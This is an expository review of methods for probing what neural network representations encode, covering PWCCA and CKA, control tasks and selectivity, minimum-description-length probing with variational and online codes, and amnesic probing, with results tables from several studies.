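PWCCA has also drawn criticism. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, trained identical networks from different initial weights and checked whether each layer was most similar to its counterpart in another network. In ten-layer image networks, PWCCA matched layers correctly only 11.1% of the time, against 99.3% for their own measure, linear CKA. In English–German Transformer encoders, however, PWCCA was correct 87.0% to 96.1% of the time, depending on where in the layer they took the vectors, and linear CKA 73.6% to 95.6%. Voita used PWCCA on the same kind of encoder, so its failure in image networks is a weak objection to her use of it.

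Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a parallel to the LM pattern in two much larger models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Both models split less common words into several tokens. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At the last token of such words and of names like "Neil Young", information about the current and previous tokens faded rapidly in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues link this to how a model combines tokens into a word or name, so the need to predict the next token may not be the only reason for the loss.

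### Why masked models did better as a starting point

By 2019, models pretrained with masked language modelling outperformed LMs when researchers adapted them to other tasks. Voita and colleagues proposed that LMs did worse because their top layers represent the current token and its context poorly. In their account, the model discards information about the current and earlier tokens and has no access to later ones. The study didn't test this explanation on any other task.

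Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, provide a controlled comparison. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same text, then fine-tuned them on twelve datasets. These are the average scores of the models with 610 million parameters, where the MLM had 40% of its tokens masked:

| Task | LM | MLM |
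|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences or sentence pairs | 83.58 | 87.00 |
| Finding names in text | 92.69 | 92.21 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 42.09 | 62.77 |
| Retrieving documents | 76.20 | 79.55 |

The MLM is better on three of the four tasks. One dataset exaggerates the gap in question answering, with the LM scoring 0.42 and the MLM 39.93. On SQuAD, a more typical dataset, the LM scores 69.42 and the MLM 77.76.

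The LM does as well as the MLM at finding names, a task that requires a label for each token. It should do worse if its main weakness were losing information about the current token. The results better fit the other half of Voita's explanation, that an LM never learns to use the words to the right. They aren't conclusive, because Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues let all models attend in both directions during fine-tuning, which may restore information that was hard to extract from the original top layer.

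Combining the two objectives can also help. A model trained for 10,000 steps on language modelling and then 32,000 on masked language modelling scored 87.85 on sentence classification, compared with 87.00 for a model trained for all 42,000 steps on masked language modelling.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the vectors from every layer on 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering, without this kind of fine-tuning. The best middle layer beat the final one by 2 to 16 percentage points on average. In Pythia, a family of LMs, the vectors for the tokens of a text were much less spread out in the middle layers, while in BERT the spread stayed more even. An image model that predicts the next patch of a picture showed the same dip in spread as Pythia, but image models with other objectives did not. Skean and colleagues therefore attribute the dip to next-item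 prediction.

This supports Voita's view that the training objective shapes what happens between layers, though BERT and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data. It is weak evidence about token reconstruction, because the spread of the vectors doesn't measure how well each one identifies its word. It also suggests that the top layer is often the wrong layer to take a representation from, even when a model's middle layers are useful for the task.

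## How can we measure what a representation encodes?

The accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's frozen vectors, can be a misleading measure of what those vectors encode. Voita and Titov trained a probe on vectors from layer 0 of ELMo, and it gave 93.7% of words the correct part of speech. When they replaced the parts of speech with random labels, the same kind of probe reached 96.3%, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes random labels better than parts of speech.

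### Control tasks

The random labels follow a method from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For each distinct word, they draw one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and give that tag to every occurrence of the word. If they draw "adverb" for "cat", every "cat" in the corpus is labelled an adverb. A probe can learn such a control task only by memorising each word's label.

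This explains the odd result at layer 0, where ELMo gives a word the same vector in every context. The control labels depend only on the word, so the probe can predict them from that vector alone. Real parts of speech also depend on context. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb.

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and they recommend probes with high selectivity. On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on control labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6, with 97.2% accuracy on real tags.

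Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0).

In a blog post about the probing paper, Voita (2020) objected that researchers who tune a probe to fail at one control task can't know whether it still suits other tasks. She and Titov wanted a measure that doesn't need this tuning.

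### Why cross-entropy is a codelength

Voita and Titov treat probing as sending a message. Alice has the representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The more regular the relation between representations and labels, the shorter the message can be.

Suppose there are four labels, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Alice can send them as 0, 10, 110 and 111. None of these strings is the beginning of another, so Bob always knows where a label ends. Weighted by probability, the lengths average 1.75 bits per label, compared with 2 bits if all four strings had the same length.

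The average code length is shortest when a label with probability p gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits. Once a string of ℓ bits is used as a codeword, no other codeword can begin with it, so it takes up a 2^−ℓ share of all possible strings. These shares can't add up to more than 1, and within that limit the average is shortest when each label's share equals its probability.

If a probe supplies the probabilities, the cost of all n labels is

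L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

This is the cross-entropy loss that a classifier minimises in training, summed over the dataset and measured in bits. For comparison, a uniform code, which assigns equal probability to all K labels without using the representations, has a length of n log₂ K bits.

But Bob can decode the message only if he has the same probabilities as Alice, so he needs the probe too. If the bits needed to send the probe didn't count, Alice could use a probe that had memorised every label. It would assign each label a probability of 1, so the labels would take no bits to send, but all the information would now be inside the probe. The full codelength therefore includes the bits needed to send the probe. Minimising this total is the principle of minimum description length (MDL), which gives MDL probing its name.

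### Two ways to pay for the probe

In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. The codelength is

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_θ∼β [Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution Alice has after training. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the code length of the weights. The second is the expected code length of the labels when the weights θ are drawn from β.

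A weight takes more bits to send if its exact value matters. Say α spreads a weight evenly between 0 and 1. If any value within an interval of width 1/8 works equally well, Alice only has to identify the interval, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the interval has to be 1/1,024 wide, she needs 10 bits. Voita and Titov chose α so that training also removes neurons the probe doesn't need.

The online code avoids sending weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and the training algorithm, and then proceed in blocks:

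1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe's probabilities to send the next block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has all the labels.

The total, with S blocks ending at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^(S−1) log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels.

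For example, 100 labels from two classes can be split into blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block always takes 10 bits. If the representations make the classes easy to tell apart, the probe needs 0.5 bits per label for the second block and 0.2 for the third. If the classes are harder to separate, it needs 0.9 and 0.6 bits per label.

| Code | First 10 labels | Next 30 | Last 60 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
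| Online, clear structure | 10 | 15 | 12 | 37 |
| Online, weak structure | 10 | 27 | 36 | 73 |
| Uniform | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |

The online code still includes bits for the probe, because the early blocks take more bits to encode while the probe is learning. To find how many, Voita and Titov take the total code length and subtract the bits the labels would take with a probe trained on the whole dataset. If the labels took 0.15 bits each with that probe in the first case, they would account for 15 of the 37 bits and the probe for the other 22. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the same quantity as the area between the learning curve and the final loss.

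### Results on real and random labels

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. Each cell gives the result for the real tags first and the control labels second, with codelengths in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, % | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
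| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

The uniform code would take about 5,100 kilobits. Both codes are shorter for the real tags than for the control tags at every layer, including layer 0, where accuracy is higher for the control tags. The control codes are more than five times as long as the real ones at layers 1 and 2, but only 1.6 to 1.7 times as long at layer 0, so Voita and Titov's statement that they are at least twice as long is wrong for layer 0.

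After pruning, the probes for real tags were also smaller than those for control labels. At layer 0, the variational method kept 33 and 49 neurons in the two hidden layers for real tags, and 214 and 137 for control labels. At layer 2, it kept 75 and 41 for real tags, and 308 and 481 for control labels. The method determines the probe's size during training, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for a suitable size by hand.

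Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings that differed in the number and size of hidden layers. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of the ten, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Layer 1 also ranked ahead of layer 2 by codelength with each of five random seeds, but the ranking by accuracy depended on the seed.

They describe codelength as stable across settings. This holds for real tags, where the online code at layer 0 stays between 163 and 173 kilobits. For control labels it ranges from 275 to 438 kilobits, and the smallest probes produce the longest codes. The choice of probe therefore changes the size of the gap between the two tasks but not their ranking.

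### Trained and untrained layers

The second comparison was between ELMo and a copy with random weights above layer 0, on seven tasks. Some concern single words or phrases, such as labelling names. Others concern pairs, such as deciding whether "the followers" and "they" refer to the same people. These are the online codelengths in kilobits:

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1, trained / random | Layer 2, trained / random |
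|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 192 / 294 | 216 / 294 |
| Phrase types | 1149 | 570 / 1081 | 680 / 1074 |
| Grammatical relations | 175 | 74 / 106 | 82 / 106 |
| Names | 40 | 27 / 35 | 26 / 35 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 212 / 365 | 245 / 363 |
| Coreference | 60 | 51 / 65 | 55 / 65 |
| Relations between nouns | 15.9 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 8.6 / 11.7 |

The trained layers always have a shorter online code and higher accuracy than the random model's layers, so on these tasks codelength mainly makes the difference more visible. For part of speech at layer 1, accuracy is 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, but the random model's code is 53% longer.

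Several of the paper's general statements have exceptions in its own results:

- Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on every task. Under the online code it is slightly better for names and for relations between nouns.
- They expect longer codes from the random model. For coreference at layer 2, the variational code is longer for the trained model (56.8 kilobits against 54.3).
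- They write that even random upper layers are better than layer 0. For coreference, the online code is 65 kilobits for the random layers and 60 for layer 0.
- They write that compression for the random model is always closer to layer 0 than to the trained model. Under the variational code, this fails for part of speech and grammatical relations.

The main result holds despite these exceptions, but they show that the two codes can give different results when differences are small. For coreference, both codes are only about four times shorter than the uniform code even at the best layer, so there is little structure to compare.

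### Is ease of extraction what probes should measure?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned the preference for simple probes. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between representation and label. A probe's average cross-entropy is

H(Y|X) + KL(p‖q)

where p stands for the true probabilities and q for the probe's. The second term is the probe's error and can't be negative. A better probe therefore always gives a better estimate, however large it is. On this view the 96.3% at layer 0 is no paradox, because a vector that identifies the word does contain the word's random label.

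Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, because learning a language involves memorising words. They point out that the ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters.

Under their definition, if no two sentences produce the same vectors, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, so mutual information can't show what BERT has added. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an enemy's encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plan but is little use to someone who can't break the code.

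Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. For part of speech, they could extract more information from BERT in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was at most 9%. For grammatical relations, they extracted more from BERT in all eleven, by at most 12%. In some languages the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. They attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data, and conclude that researchers should formalise "ease of extraction", though they don't attempt it.

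Voita and Titov reply that codelength already does this. The cost of the labels is related to mutual information, and the cost of the probe measures the effort of extraction. They also show that the average saving over a code based only on label frequencies can't exceed the mutual information:

H(Y) − E[L(Y|X)] ≤ I(Y; X)

The disagreement is about whether a probe should measure what an ideal observer could learn from the vectors or what a particular learner can extract with limited effort. The second measure is more useful for comparing layers, because the first may give every layer the same score. However, codelength depends on the choice of learner, as the varying control codes show.

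### Dependence on the amount of data

Codelength also depends on the number of labeled examples. Whitney and colleagues plot a probe's loss against the number of training examples. Codelength is the area under this curve up to the size of the dataset, so representations that the probe learns from quickly tend to have shorter codelengths on a small dataset, while those that give a low final loss tend to have shorter ones on a large dataset.

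Suppose one representation requires 0.3 bits for every label, while another requires 1 bit for each of the first 100 labels and 0.1 bits for each one after that. The first looks better for 100 labels, because it requires 30 bits in total and the second requires 100, but the second looks better for 1,000 labels, where it requires 190 bits and the first requires 300.

The best ELMo layer also changed with the amount of data. On Voita and Titov's part-of-speech task, Whitney and colleagues found that layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 examples, but layer 1 had the shortest with 474,838. Voita and Titov compared layers on the same large dataset, so their ranking holds for that amount of data but might not hold for a rare language with a few hundred labelled words.

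Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε and counting only the cost above it:

SDL = Σᵢ max(0, Lᵢ − ε)

Lᵢ is the expected loss after training on i examples, and SDL stands for surplus description length. With a target of 0.2 bits in the example above, the slow learner has an SDL of 100 × 0.8 = 80 bits. The fast learner never reaches the target, so its SDL grows without limit. On the small ELMo dataset, no layer reached the target, and the method produced only lower bounds instead of identifying a best layer. However, the researcher has to choose the target, and a different one can change the ranking.

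Dividing the uniform codelength by the online codelength gives a compression score that still depends on the size of the dataset. In the example, the slow learner's score would rise from 1 with 100 labels to 5.3 with 1,000, although the representation is the same. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses this score to compare languages with datasets of different sizes.

### Are the test sets to blame?

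Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that much of the trouble with accuracy comes from the test data. In a widely used part-of-speech dataset, they found that 97% of test items also occur in the training data with only one label, so a probe can memorise the answers. They removed these items and compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy. Their larger probe scored 84.3% on the trained model's vectors and 48.8% on the random model's, a gap of 35.5 points, compared with about 14 before the removal.

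Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that MDL probes may be unnecessary for large datasets. They also cite an approximation in which the number of bits needed to describe a simple probe depends only on its number of parameters and the number of examples, so it would be the same for two sets of vectors. But Voita and Titov, who used nonlinear probes, needed several times more bits to describe the probe for control labels than for real tags. Filtering is a good remedy for telling trained vectors from random ones, but it doesn't measure how much data or how large a probe is needed to extract the information. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say their results are not a general criticism of MDL probing.

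### Use on large language models

*PolyPythias* (2025) applies codelength to fifty training runs of the Pythia language models. It compares each model's codelength on linguistic tasks with that of the same model before training. The ratio between the two began to improve after about 1,000 training steps and settled at around 10,000. Its final value differed between models below and above about 100 million parameters.

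Control tasks are also still in use. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses selectivity in a study of BERT and newer models such as Llama and OLMo-2. It reports that word identity is strongly encoded in early layers and harder to extract in later ones, while grammatical endings remain easy to detect throughout. Voita and colleagues found a similar fading of word identity in their language model.

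*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to states from a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching in a given state will succeed. Success is more common for early states, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The average margin was 0.284 for probes on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for those on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

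### Encoded is not the same as used

Accuracy and codelength both come from a separate classifier, so they don't show whether the model itself uses the information. A model can encode information that its later computations don't use.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing information from BERT's final vectors. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, deleted the directions in the vectors that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT received the unaltered text as input, and its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

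| Property | Probe accuracy, % | Word prediction without the property, % | Without random directions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Probes could detect the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not harm word prediction. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction, though six is a small sample for such a test.

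When the words BERT had to predict were masked, as in most of its training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. So a property that is irrelevant in one setting may matter a little in another. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and an earlier layer may already have used the information.

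Elazar and colleagues tested probe accuracy, not codelength, but a short code also doesn't show whether the model uses a property, because computing it doesn't require changing the model. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) therefore uses online codelength and control tasks to measure what the vectors in a time series model encode, and then erases the linear information about a property to test whether the model depends on it.
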